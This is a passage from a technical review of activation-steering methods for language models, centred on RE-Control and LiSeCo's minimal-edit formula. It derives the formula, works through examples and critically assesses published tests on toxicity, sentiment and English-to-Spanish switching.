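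This is encouraging, since V inherits the reward model's weaknesses. But HH-RLHF already contains many harmful requests, so the new questions weren't very far from the training data. The new questions were also all harmful, so they can't be used to measure whether steering makes a model refuse harmless ones.

Ashrafi and colleagues tested V on two more datasets without retraining it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers 19 categories of harm, RE-Control trained on HH-RLHF won 78% of comparisons judged by Llama and 65% of those judged by DeepSeek. On Nectar, which ranks responses from many language models, it won only 31% and 34%, respectively. Pref-CTRL's win rates were about two percentage points higher in each case. The reference responses differ between datasets, so the lower win rates on Nectar may be due more to stronger reference responses than to a failure of V.

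### Searching without a value function

Training the value function is also the main upfront work in RE-Control. Kanai and colleagues avoid this with their method, adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP), which adds noise to the last-layer hidden states and shifts that noise towards the samples with high rewards. For each prompt, AISP generates 32 responses in each of 32 rounds. It centres each new round's noise on the weighted average of the previous round's noise, and returns the best response from any round.

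In the first round, a response with reward r gets a weight proportional to exp(r/λ). With λ = 0.3, the value used for Llama-3-8B on SHP, a response that scores 0.3 higher gets 2.7 times the weight. Later rounds also correct for how far the centre has moved. As λ approaches zero, a single round picks the sample with the highest reward, so Best-of-N is a special case.

Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with RE-Control and with Best-of-N at 1,024 responses per prompt, using three language models, two datasets and two reward models for steering. They used UltraRM to score the final responses. RE-Control scored lower than both other methods in all twelve combinations, often by a wide margin. On SHP with Llama-3-8B and UltraRM, the average rewards were −9.28 for RE-Control, −2.38 for Best-of-N and −1.39 for AISP.

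Other measurements suggest that RE-Control was badly tuned in these runs. In one test on SHP, the KL divergence between the steered and unedited models, which is zero when their probabilities are identical, was 0.172 for RE-Control and 2.98 to 140.9 for different settings of AISP, so RE-Control had hardly changed the model. On HH-RLHF, it changed the model too much. With the second reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, RE-Control's diversity on Vicuna was 0.072, against 0.874 for Best-of-N, and on Gemma3-4B it was practically zero, meaning that the text consisted of repetition.

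In these tests, only a learning rate was tuned for RE-Control, and its other settings came from the original code. Settings that suit one reward model can be far too weak or far too strong for another, so the results are good evidence that RE-Control is easy to tune badly, but they don't reliably show what it can do when tuned well.

AISP also uses far more computation per prompt than RE-Control. With Llama-3-8B, one round of 32 responses took AISP 7.75 seconds, so 32 rounds take about four minutes. RE-Control needed about 0.8 seconds per prompt with the same model, based on the original timings. AISP's initial saving in data is gone after 341 prompts, by which point it has generated 349,000 responses, as many as RE-Control needed to train V on SHP. AISP makes more sense for a few important prompts or a reward that keeps changing, and RE-Control for heavy use with a fixed reward.

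AISP's advantage over Best-of-N appears smaller when GPT-4 compares the responses than when the reward model scores them. On SHP with Llama-3-8B and UltraRM, GPT-4 rated AISP's response better 51.3% of the time and Best-of-N's 42.0%. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna and the same reward model, each won 25% and the rest were draws.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search that penalises each edit by how much it changes the next-token probabilities. The researchers tested four models from 1.2 to 14 billion parameters on 500 SHP prompts. Their method earned a higher reward than AISP on three of them, including 10.25 against 10.00 on the largest, Phi-4, while AISP scored higher on Llama-3-8B. They acknowledge that these results are limited evidence of quality because the same reward model was used for both steering and scoring.

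Their coding test avoids that problem by using the share of unit tests that a program passes as the reward. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the method reached a pass rate of 73.9%, compared with 70.3% for Best-of-N, but with Llama-3-8B both reached 73.3%. Entesari and colleagues say RE-Control gave inferior results in their experiments too, but they leave it out of their tables for lack of computing resources, so readers can't check how they tuned it.

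### Learning which feature to amplify

The gradient of V is a list of thousands of numbers, from which an operator can learn little about what an edit does. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) restricts edits to directions that people can try to label. These directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. At each token, a trained policy takes the activation in one layer as input and selects a single feature to amplify, so there is a record of which feature was amplified at each token. The reward is success at the task, such as a correct answer. A value function, called the critic, helps train the policy but doesn't compute the edits.

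On Gemma-2 2B, steering raised accuracy on all eight reported benchmarks, by 0.19 to 7.66 points. Several of these gains look less impressive when compared with the controls. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, most of the gain came from preventing invalid answers. Steering raised accuracy from 52.06% to 55.37%, but simply forcing the unsteered model to answer A, B, C or D raised it to 55.19%. Adding steering to the forced-answer setup gained only another 0.36 points.

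On HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, the learned policy raised the score from 41.46% to 49.12%. Always amplifying the most active feature instead gave 48.03%, and the unsteered score varied by 9 points across three random seeds. The strongest evidence for the learned policy comes from a test of social bias with ambiguous questions, where it raised accuracy from 60.17% to 65.86%. Amplifying the most active feature or a random one slightly lowered accuracy on that test.

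Cho and colleagues also found that, on the bias test, the critic gave higher values to answers that steering corrected than to answers that steering spoiled. On MMLU, its values barely distinguished the two. RE-Control's edits directly follow its value function, V, so they would lack a useful direction if V were equally uninformative.

The record of choices is a limited explanation, because a feature's label doesn't always match the tasks it helps with. A feature labelled "emotional relationships" helped to solve speed calculations, while one labelled "mathematical notation" failed on some arithmetic. Cho and colleagues show that another form of learned, token-by-token steering can work, but they don't test whether it works better than RE-Control.

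### Tests on newer models

The newest model in any published test of RE-Control appears to be gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) compares RE-Control with the paper's own method, BRT-Align, on five models, including gpt-oss-20b. BRT-Align's value function predicts how unsafe a response will become if the model continues unedited, and the method changes an activation only when that prediction crosses a threshold. To make the comparison fair, Karnik and Bansal used the same safety measure, a classifier of offensive language, as RE-Control's reward.

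Karnik and Bansal's detection test bears directly on RE-Control's central assumption, that a small network can predict from an activation how a response will end. They used each value function to predict which responses to prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset would be unsafe. Both versions of BRT-Align did significantly better than RE-Control, including the one that uses the final score as the target at every token. RE-Control's way of training V may therefore not be the best one. However, they always selected the model's most likely token, which removes the random variation that makes final scores a noisy target.

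More recent papers tend not to use RE-Control as a baseline. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites it as related work but compares its own method for steering towards preferences with DPO and two other techniques. There seem to be no published tests of RE-Control on the leading models of 2026. Outside researchers can't run such tests on closed models, because the method needs access to the activations.

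## LiSeCo: the smallest edit that satisfies a limit

With LiSeCo, the user sets a limit, such as a toxicity score of at most 0.1, and a formula gives the edit, whereas RE-Control's users have to tune the strength of its edits.

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024) presented the first version of LiSeCo at a NeurIPS workshop under the title *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*. It could only set an upper bound on the probability from a two-class probe. Cheng and Amo Alonso have since revised and retitled the paper, adding a lower bound, other kinds of probe and a choice of which layers to edit.

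### Steering and control

Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish steering from control. Steering pushes activations in a chosen direction, and the user learns only afterwards how far they moved, whereas control keeps them within a set bound, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a house. By this definition RE-Control is a steering method, despite its origins in control theory, because it doesn't require the edited activations to meet any condition.

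The case for control in LiSeCo rests on two requirements. Activations must stay out of the disallowed region, and they should otherwise remain as close as possible to those of the unedited model. The second requirement is meant to protect the quality of the text, since the model already writes fluently and any departure from its own activations risks making the text worse. An edit should therefore move an activation only as far as the limit. Activations that already comply should stay as they are, so if most of what a model writes is harmless, most of its behaviour doesn't change.

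This argument is attractive when someone can state the limit in advance and measure it. It is less useful when the aim is to make answers as helpful as possible, since there is no obvious level at which to stop. It also assumes that Euclidean length measures disturbance well, which later work disputes.

### One probe per layer

LiSeCo needs a set of texts and a function that scores them for the attribute. For toxicity, Cheng and Amo Alonso use 30,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and score each from 0 to 1 with an existing classifier. They run the comments through the language model and record the last token's activation at each layer, because only that activation can depend on the whole comment.

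They then fit a separate probe for each layer ℓ by choosing the weights w_ℓ that minimise

(1/N) Σ loss(ν(w_ℓ · h(ℓ)), a)

where a is the classifier's score for a comment, N is the number of comments, and ν is the probe's output function, such as the sigmoid. Training takes about two minutes per layer on one GPU.

The probes learn from graded scores, where these are available, because the user will set a numerical limit. A probe trained only to separate toxic from harmless text might put every comment on the correct side of 0.5 and still be badly wrong about which ones should score 0.1. But when the scores come from another classifier, the probe also learns that classifier's mistakes.

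The probe is trained on complete comments, but in use it scores the activation at every token, often mid-sentence. The method therefore relies on the probe also working on unfinished text.

### From one joint problem to one per layer

For a single token, LiSeCo's joint problem is to satisfy the limit at every chosen layer with the smallest total squared length. A solution also has to account for how each activation depends on the edit before it:

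h(ℓ+1) = f_{ℓ+1}(h(ℓ) + u(ℓ))

where f_{ℓ+1} is the computation in the next layer. This condition makes the problem hard. An edit at layer 10 changes the input to layer 11, and through it the size of the edits needed at every later layer. A slightly larger edit early on might make several later ones unnecessary.

Dynamic programming, the textbook approach, finds the best edit for the last layer first and works backwards. But each layer is a complicated nonlinear function of thousands of numbers, so there is no formula for the best edits, and a numerical search could return a poor solution. The search would also require backward passes through the model for every token.

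Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore drop the condition that links the layers. Each layer takes the activation it receives, including the effects of earlier edits, and makes the shortest edit that satisfies its own limit:

minimise ‖u‖² subject to α_min ≤ ν(w · (h + u)) ≤ α_max

These edits still satisfy every limit in the joint problem, because the method checks each activation as it arrives, but their total size may be larger than necessary. Suppose an activation is a single number that must not exceed 1 at either of two layers, and the second layer doubles its input. If the activation starts at 1, the layerwise method changes nothing at the first layer. The activation then becomes 2 at the second layer, so the method subtracts 1, for a total squared length of 1. Subtracting 0.4 at the first layer and 0.2 at the second would also satisfy both limits, with a total squared length of only 0.2.

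Cheng and Amo Alonso argue that missing the true minimum matters little, because squared length is only a proxy for similarity to the original model. This is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that LiSeCo disturbs the model as little as possible. Each edit is the smallest possible at its own layer, given the earlier edits, but the combined edits may be far from the minimum.

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object mainly that LiSeCo's edits are reactive, meaning that each is calculated without accounting for how later layers will affect it. Their method approximates every layer by a linear function, which makes the backward calculation practical. They found that these approximations are similar for different activations at the same layer, so one set can serve many inputs.

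At each layer, Skifstad and colleagues' edit is (β − v · h)Kv, where v is a unit vector for the concept, β is the target for v · h, and the matrix K accounts for the layers ahead. If K were the identity matrix, this would be the shortest edit that reaches the target. The drawback of planning ahead is that their method penalises missing the target instead of forbidding it, so they can only bound the error. The method also aims for a single value, so it edits any activation that isn't exactly on target, including some that LiSeCo would leave unchanged.

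### Deriving the formula

The problem at one layer has an exact solution. Suppose the score is too high. Since ν is strictly increasing, the condition ν(w · (h + u)) ≤ α_max is the same as

w · (h + u) ≤ ν⁻¹(α_max)

where ν⁻¹ reverses ν. The activations that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat surface. The task is to find the nearest point in it.

Any edit can be split into a part along w and a part perpendicular to w:

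u = cw + v, with w · v = 0

Its squared length is c²‖w‖² + ‖v‖². The perpendicular part adds length but has no effect on the score, so the shortest edit has v = 0. The score's input is then

w · (h + cw) = w · h + c‖w‖²

It must fall to ν⁻¹(α_max), and going any further would only make the edit longer. Solving for c gives

u = (ν⁻¹(α) − w · h) w / ‖w‖²

with α = α_max. If the score is too low, the same argument applies with α = α_min. If the score is already within the bounds, u = 0 satisfies the limit and no edit can be shorter. The length of the edit is |ν⁻¹(α) − w · h| / ‖w‖, the distance from h to the surface.

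For a sigmoid probe, ν⁻¹(α) = ln(α / (1 − α)). The 2024 version uses ln(1/p − 1) instead, where p is the ceiling, because its w points away from toxicity.

To generate a token, the model runs as usual except at the chosen layers. At each of these, LiSeCo computes the probe's score, adds u to the activation if the score is out of bounds, and passes the result to the next layer. With activations of 4,096 numbers and 24 edited layers, this adds about 200,000 multiplications per token, compared with more than a billion for RE-Control's thirty gradient updates.

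### An example with two coordinates

Take w = (3, 4), a sigmoid probe and a ceiling of 0.1. Then ‖w‖² = 25, and ν⁻¹(0.1) = ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.20.

For h = (0.4, 0.2), w · h = 2, so the score is about 0.88, well above the ceiling. The edit is

u = (−2.20 − 2)(3, 4)/25 ≈ (−0.50, −0.67)

which has length 0.84. The edited activation is about (−0.10, −0.47), and its score is 0.1. Changing only the first coordinate could also bring the score down to 0.1, but the edit would need a length of 1.40.

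For h = (−1, 0), w · h = −3 and the score is about 0.05, which is already below the ceiling, so the method makes no edit.

The next table adds a third activation, (1, 1), and compares LiSeCo with a fixed push of length 0.84 in the same direction:

| Activation | Score before | Length of LiSeCo's edit | Score after LiSeCo | Score after the fixed push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0007 |
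| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (1, 1) | 0.999 | 1.84 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

The fixed push is right for the second activation, unnecessary for the first and much too weak for the third. Cheng and Amo Alonso write that both the size and the direction of their edit depend on the activation. However, the direction can only be w or its opposite, depending on which bound the score has crossed, while RE-Control's gradient is not limited to two directions.

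The example also shows why the probe's calibration matters, since an overconfident probe leads to a smaller edit for the same nominal limit. A probe with weights (6, 8) puts the same activations above 0.5 as one with weights (3, 4), but its scores are more extreme. It scores (0.4, 0.2) at 0.98 instead of 0.88, yet an edit of length 0.62 is enough to lower that score to 0.1.

Cheng and Amo Alonso prove the formula using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, standard tests for a constrained minimum. The formula in the main text is correct, but the proof in the appendix has ν(α) where it should have ν⁻¹(α). In the example, implementing the misprinted formula would leave the score at 0.63.

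### What the formula guarantees

After an edit, the probe's score for that token at that layer is within the bounds, apart from rounding error. This follows from the algebra, so it holds for any prompt, including one unlike anything in the training data. The next layer transforms the activation, and its score may go out of bounds again until the next edit.

The guarantee would hold even for a probe trained on random labels, whose score has nothing to do with toxicity. Any evidence that the edit affects toxicity therefore has to come from separate tests, starting with the probe's accuracy on held-out text.

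The abstract of the 2024 version described the method as guaranteed, in probability, to steer the model's output into the allowed region. In the revised version, Cheng and Amo Alonso limit the guarantee to the activations and treat the effect on the output as a hypothesis to test. They also give a sufficient condition for the guarantee to extend to the output, but acknowledge that this condition rarely holds in practice.

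The formula doesn't limit the size of the edit either. The smallest edit that satisfies a strict limit can be very large, especially if the activation is far from the allowed region or the probe's weights are small. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the same rule to push probe probabilities to 0.9999 or 0.0001 and reached the target every time, as the algebra implies. The median edit length for each task ranged from 3.6 to 12.4, but the longest edit reached 249. Most of the largest edits were in late layers. Activations vary in length from layer to layer, so these numbers alone don't show how large the edits were relative to the activations.

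The text changed much less than the probe's near-certain scores might suggest. Gao and colleagues had a language model rate the strength of the intended sentiment, from 1 to 10, in continuations of neutral film-review prompts. Across the 160 cases with valid output under every condition, the average rating rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with it.

### Where else the formula appears

LiSeCo isn't the only source of this formula. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, introduced a method called GCAV that takes a logistic probe, scales its weights to unit length, and looks for the smallest multiple of that vector that satisfies a probability limit. Their probe includes a constant b, so its score is σ(w · h + b), where σ is the sigmoid. The resulting edit is

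u = (ν⁻¹(α) − b − w · h) w / ‖w‖²

This is LiSeCo's formula with the constant included, and GCAV also makes no edit when the limit already holds. Zhang and colleagues fix the direction in advance and optimise only the strength. LiSeCo's derivation allows any edit and shows that this direction is best, so it also justifies GCAV's choice of direction.

The two methods differ more in how they train the probe. GCAV uses a small set of contrasting prompt pairs, for example 100, in which one prompt might request an insulting comment and the other a polite one. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues keep only the prompts whose responses show or lack the concept as intended. The probe then learns to recognise activations that lead to toxic text, rather than those produced by reading it. This makes it more like RE-Control's value function, which also predicts what the model will write.

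GCAV can control several concepts at once, for example by reducing toxicity while increasing formality. Satisfying one limit may break another if their directions aren't perpendicular, so Zhang and colleagues choose all the strengths together with a numerical solver. They minimise the sum of the absolute strengths, which generally differs from the length of the combined edit. For example, if two perpendicular edits have lengths 3 and 4, the lengths sum to 7, but together the edits move the activation by only 5. LiSeCo has no version for several limits yet.

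RAPTOR uses the same rule as GCAV but aims to fit a better probe. Activations have so many coordinates that a flat surface can often separate the training examples perfectly, as Gao and colleagues found in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. Training can then keep lowering an ordinary logistic probe's loss by making its weights larger, so the probe's confidence and the location of the 0.1 surface depend on when training stops. RAPTOR penalizes large weights and uses held-out data to choose the strength of the penalty.

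This also makes the probe's direction more stable. Gao and colleagues repeatedly refitted the probes with a fifth of the training examples removed. The median similarity between the resulting directions, where 1 means identical, was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for a logistic probe with a preset penalty. Since every edit follows the probe's direction, a less stable direction makes the edits less stable too.

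*DIAL* (2026) keeps the projection onto a half-space but replaces the fixed probe with a small network. At each token, the network takes an instruction such as "Keep it short" and the activations of recent tokens, and outputs a direction and a threshold. The user sets how strongly the model should follow the instruction. One network can serve many instructions, whereas LiSeCo needs new probes for every attribute. After the projection, a further step can restore some or all of the activation's original length.

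The paper introducing DIAL criticises earlier projection methods, including LiSeCo, for training on examples that either follow an instruction or don't, with nothing in between. The criticism is only partly fair to LiSeCo, whose sentiment probes are trained on scores across the range from 0 to 1. However, those scores describe text that people wrote, while DIAL's network is trained on the model's own next-token probabilities at different strengths of the instruction, which are closer to what the user wants to control.

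### Relation to transport maps and LoReFT

Cheng and Amo Alonso also compare LiSeCo with Linear-AcT, a method from *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024). It uses activations from two sets of examples, such as toxic and non-toxic text, and learns a map that turns the first distribution into the second. In LiSeCo's terms, the edit is

u = Mh + β

where M is a diagonal matrix, so the method scales and shifts each coordinate separately. The user sets how much of the shift to apply, from 0 to 1.

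Outside the allowed region, LiSeCo's edit has the same form, with

M = −wwᵀ / ‖w‖² and β = ν⁻¹(α) w / ‖w‖²

The first term removes the activation's component along w, and the second adds back the amount that the limit allows. (One statement of β in the paper omits the square on ‖w‖, which would make the second term five times too large in the example.) LiSeCo and Linear-AcT both make edits that are linear in h plus a constant, but LiSeCo isn't a special case of Linear-AcT because wwᵀ usually isn't diagonal. LiSeCo moves h along w by an amount that depends on a combination of its coordinates, while Linear-AcT can change each coordinate independently.

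Linear-AcT is designed to make edited activations resemble those of non-toxic text, with a similar spread. LiSeCo moves every activation whose score exceeds the ceiling to the nearest point where the score is exactly 0.1, although ordinary non-toxic text wouldn't all score 0.1. Linear-AcT, however, has no limit that each activation must meet, and it treats the coordinates as independent to save computation.

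LoReFT, introduced in *ReFT* (2024), is a way to fine-tune a model by training small edits to its activations. As *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) sets out, it picks a few perpendicular directions and replaces the activation's components along them with new, learned values. If the rows of R are these directions, each of length 1, the edit is

u = Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where training determines R, W and b. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that this is the shortest edit for which R(h + u) = Wh + b. The reason is the same as before, since any movement perpendicular to the chosen directions adds length without helping to meet the condition. With a single direction w/‖w‖ and a constant target of ν⁻¹(α)/‖w‖, the formula becomes LiSeCo's edit for an activation outside the limit.

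But LoReFT isn't designed to keep edits small overall. Its edit is the shortest way to reach a target learned in training, and that target may be far away. LoReFT also requires an exact value where LiSeCo allows a range, so it has no rule for leaving an activation unchanged if it already satisfies the limit. The variant DiReFT doesn't require perpendicular directions or subtract the old components, so the minimum-length result no longer applies.

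The smallest edit can be a fixed vector, depending on the condition it must satisfy. *Representation Surgery* (2024) considers edits that move the average activation of one class, such as toxic text, to the average of another. Among edits of the form Mh + β, the one with the smallest mean squared length adds the difference between the two averages to every activation in the class. Varying the edit between activations would increase the mean squared length without moving the average any closer. LiSeCo's edits vary because its limit applies to each activation separately.

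## What the tests of minimal-perturbation steering found

LiSeCo's formula guarantees a probe score but not a change in the generated text, so Cheng and Amo Alonso tested whether its edits also changed what Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and the smaller Gemma-2-2b wrote. They tried to make the models' continuations of a prompt less toxic or less negative, and to switch them from English to Spanish.

The LiSeCo tests used prompts chosen by first running the unedited models. For half of each set, the unedited continuation was toxic, negative or in English, and for the other half it wasn't. The first half tests whether steering fixes unwanted text, and the second half tests whether it leaves acceptable text alone.

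| | Toxicity | Sentiment | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts for training and checking the probes | 30,000 online comments | 30,000 reviews and tweets | 2,000 translated sentences |
| Probe accuracy in the middle layers | about 90% | just above 80% | nearly 100% |
| Test prompts | 160 to 186 | 500 | 200 |

One alternative to LiSeCo was the instruction-tuned version of each model, prompted to avoid harmful and negative content or to continue in Spanish. The other two, Activation Addition and Linear-AcT, edit activations. Cheng and Amo Alonso checked whether the text stayed natural by measuring its perplexity, which is how poorly a language model (here Qwen-2.5-3B) predicts it. Lower perplexity usually means more natural text.

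Activation Addition was a weak baseline in these tests. Its vector came from a single pair of words, such as "toxicity" and "kindness". Cheng and Amo Alonso describe the output as repetitive at every strength of 1 or more, but also give 1 as the best strength. For sentiment, they list "optimism" as the starting point and "despair" as the target, which would make the text more negative unless the order is a misprint. Linear-AcT, which learns its edit from two sets of examples, is the more useful comparison.

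### From the probe's score to the text

Probe accuracy levelled off at around layer 8, so the main tests edit the layers from there on. On Llama, a toxicity probe trained on 250 labelled comments was almost as good as one trained on 24,000.

Cheng and Amo Alonso then set a series of target ranges, each 0.02 wide, from one around 0.01 to one around 0.99. After editing, the activations' scores fell in the chosen range for every model and task. This follows from the algebra, so the result mainly confirms that the code works.

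As the target moved from 0.99 to 0.01, the share of toxic, negative or English continuations fell steadily in all three models. Only the language task covered nearly the full range, from almost all English to almost all Spanish. Sentiment shifted less and toxicity the least, and some toxic and negative text remained even at the most extreme targets.

Lowering the target therefore reliably reduces unwanted text, but users can't tell from the target how much will remain. Someone who wants at most 5% of continuations to be toxic has to try several settings and measure the results. This weakens one of LiSeCo's attractions, that users can state a limit in units of the attribute.

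Graded training labels don't seem to explain why some attributes were harder to control than others. The sentiment labels were spread between 0 and 1, while nearly all the toxicity and language labels were close to 0 or 1. Yet language was the easiest attribute to control and toxicity the hardest.

Cheng and Amo Alonso used a range of 0 to 0.005 to compare LiSeCo with other methods. On prompts that would otherwise lead to unwanted text, LiSeCo was best at switching to Spanish and produced the text with the lowest perplexity. It reduced negativity about as well as Linear-AcT and better than the other two methods. On toxicity it was competitive but had no clear lead.

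The sample outputs show how small the changes can be. Given the prompt "Every Monday we publish the most unbelievable stories", Mistral continues with "of climbing stupidity submitted by our readers" both without steering and with a ceiling of 0.1. With a ceiling of 0.01, it writes "of climbing weirdness and hubris" instead. Gemma's continuation changes more. Without steering, it is about a former teacher charged with sexual assault, and with a ceiling of 0.01 it is about a man who stole a cow and tried to sell it as his pet dog.

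### Leaving acceptable text alone

On the other half of the prompts, where the unedited text was already acceptable, LiSeCo's continuations had nearly the same attribute scores and perplexity as the unedited ones. Instruction-tuned prompting and Activation Addition made the text less natural, as did Linear-AcT to a lesser extent. Cheng and Amo Alonso attribute the difference to the fact that LiSeCo can abstain from editing, while the other methods always intervene.

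This explanation is plausible, but similar scores don't prove that the method made no edits, because small edits could have barely changed the scores. The probes also make mistakes. A toxicity probe that is wrong about one comment in ten will sometimes trigger an edit to a harmless sentence, especially with a ceiling as low as 0.005.

Gao and colleagues tested RAPTOR, which applied the same rule with targets of 0.9999 or 0.0001, and recorded whether the activation needed an edit for each combination of prompt and layer. Even with these extreme targets, many activations needed no edit. The share that did need one ranged from 54%, for steering neutral text away from hate speech, to 83%, for steering true statements towards falsehood.

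LiSeCo leaves some activations unedited because its probes rarely give moderate scores. Such a probe can score a neutral sentence below 0.0001 for hate speech. An edit at one layer can also bring the activation within the target at the next, so the counts for different layers aren't independent.

Even if LiSeCo makes no edit at one layer, the text may still change, because it can make edits at other layers or tokens. If LiSeCo runs at 24 layers while the model writes 50 tokens, it makes 1,200 checks, and the output is certain to match the unedited model's only if none of them leads to an edit. The tests support the weaker claim that LiSeCo does little damage to text that was already acceptable.

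### Which layers to edit

Cheng and Amo Alonso compared six choices of layers on the English-to-Spanish task. Each cell gives the average probability that the text is Spanish, according to a language classifier, followed by its perplexity:

| Edited layers | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.437 / 10.6 | 0.456 / 10.2 | 0.467 / 16.2 |
| Middle only | 0.783 / 9.0 | 0.456 / 11.1 | 0.574 / 8.6 |
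| Last only | 0.400 / 8.6 | 0.446 / 10.6 | 0.416 / 7.8 |
| All before layer 8 | 0.803 / 14.1 | 0.456 / 10.7 | 0.763 / 19.5 |
| Layer 8 and later | 0.987 / 11.0 | 0.919 / 10.6 | 0.988 / 11.8 |
| All | 0.987 / 21.5 | 0.964 / 10.4 | 0.975 / 41.8 |

Editing from layer 8 onwards worked best for Llama and Mistral. Editing the early layers as well didn't produce more Spanish, but it doubled Llama's perplexity and more than tripled Mistral's. Cheng and Amo Alonso suggest that the first layers are still building up a representation of the input's meaning, so changes there do more harm. For Gemma, however, editing all the layers produced more Spanish than starting at layer 8, with slightly lower perplexity.

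Gemma's probability was about 0.45 with four different choices of layers, which suggests that those edits did almost nothing and that 0.45 is roughly the starting value for these prompts, so it probably doesn't represent partial success. If so, editing the middle layer alone made a real difference in Llama, but editing the last layer alone had little effect in any model, even though it brought that layer's probe score within the limit.

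RE-Control's published experiments edit only the last layer, where LiSeCo worked poorly. LiSeCo needed many layers to work well. A test that forced both methods to use the same layer could therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

### Text unlike the training data

The language probes learned from ordinary translated sentences. To see whether they still worked on other kinds of text, Cheng and Amo Alonso took 100 English samples each from a poetry collection, the proceedings of the European Parliament and a set of coding examples. They kept the same probes and the same limit of 0.005, and measured the average probability that the continuation was Spanish:

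| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| Parliamentary speeches | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama and Mistral hardly changed on poems and speeches and did only slightly worse on code, where they tended to write comments in Spanish. Gemma did much worse, and Cheng and Amo Alonso found that it often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. For example, when given a line of code that defines a list of even numbers, it continued in Portuguese.

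Gemma's low scores therefore include two kinds of failure. Sometimes the model stayed in English, and sometimes it switched to the wrong language. The second kind was foreseeable because the probe was trained only on English and Spanish. Activations for Portuguese text must fall on one side of the probe's surface or the other, and those on the Spanish side get no further correction.

The test covers only language, the attribute easiest to detect and control. Toxicity and sentiment depend more on context, so their probes may well be less reliable on unfamiliar text. Cheng and Amo Alonso warn that LiSeCo may work less well outside the training data and advise users to train the probes on text that resembles their application.

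Cheng and Amo Alonso also found that LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted attribute. Llama and Mistral usually switched to Spanish straight after an English prompt, but Gemma took several more words. After the prompt "This flight is not the only option if you want", it wrote a full English sentence about flying to Honolulu and began another with "You can also take a vuelo de avión". This delay is a minor flaw when the goal is to change language, but if the goal is to avoid toxicity, the first few words might be the harmful ones. They therefore recommend using LiSeCo to prevent unwanted text rather than to recover from it.

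### The grader and the measure of quality

For toxicity and sentiment, the same classifier scored the training texts and graded the output. If it misclassifies swearing among friends as abuse, the probe learns to avoid friendly swearing, and the absence of such swearing is then counted as a success. The tests therefore show that LiSeCo can move text in the direction the classifier measures, but provide less evidence about toxicity or negativity as a person would judge it. The language task is more convincing because its training labels are the languages of the sentences, and anyone can see whether a reply is in Spanish.

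The other weakness is that perplexity is the only numerical measure of quality. It doesn't measure whether a continuation makes sense after its prompt, and repetitive text often scores well because it is easy to predict. One of Llama's unedited continuations mentions three times that a player was banned for life for biting an opponent.

The first version of the paper used different measures. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues trained their probes on toxicity labels from human annotators and graded the output with a separate classifier trained on tweets. They also rated the naturalness of the text themselves, from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced it. These ratings didn't correlate with perplexity, because some degenerate text had low perplexity. This is a good reason to be cautious about the revised version, which relies on perplexity alone.

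The 2024 results broadly agreed with the later ones. LiSeCo reduced toxicity in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and a lower ceiling led to fewer toxic continuations. With a ceiling of 0.01, it did about as well on Llama as instruction tuning, and the raters still found the text natural. But the comparison used only 25 prompts for Llama and 37 for each of the other two, those on which the unedited model wrote something toxic. In Llama and Pythia, the share of toxic texts also exceeded the ceiling.

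They suspected that probe quality was responsible, so they checked how closely the probes agreed with the outside classifier on the generated text. The rank correlation was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia, the last indistinguishable from zero. Probe accuracy on held-out comments ranked the models in the opposite order, with 89.6% for Pythia, 87.2% for Llama and 86.0% for Mistral. The accuracy differences are small and there are only three models, so the reversal could be chance. Still, a user who chose the model with the most accurate probes would have chosen Pythia, whose probes agreed least with the classifier on generated text.

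The first version also reported speed. On Llama, generating a token took 0.132 seconds with LiSeCo and 0.113 without it, and the slowdown across the three models was between 8% and 17%. LiSeCo was the slowest method tested, by a small margin. The formula requires little arithmetic, so most of the delay probably comes from interrupting the model at every layer to check the score.

### A separate test on eight models

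*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested LiSeCo on more models and with a better measure of quality. It covers eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and all twelve ways of switching between English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. The study isn't fully independent, since Amo Alonso also co-wrote the LiSeCo paper.

Each model reads a short story in one language, without its ending, and writes the final sentence. Nothing in the prompt asks for another language, so any switch has to come from the edit. A sentence counts as a success only if it passes all of these tests:

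- A language classifier identifies it as the target language.
- Its meaning is closer to a plausible ending than to an implausible one, as measured by a multilingual model that turns sentences into vectors.
- Its perplexity is not unusually high compared with text that the unedited model writes in that language.

For the last test, Michaelov and colleagues use a simple model based on how often short sequences of words occur. They avoid neural language models because these tend to repeat themselves and may therefore rate repetitive text as natural. The combined score addresses this main problem with using Qwen's perplexity alone, and also checks whether the text fits the story.

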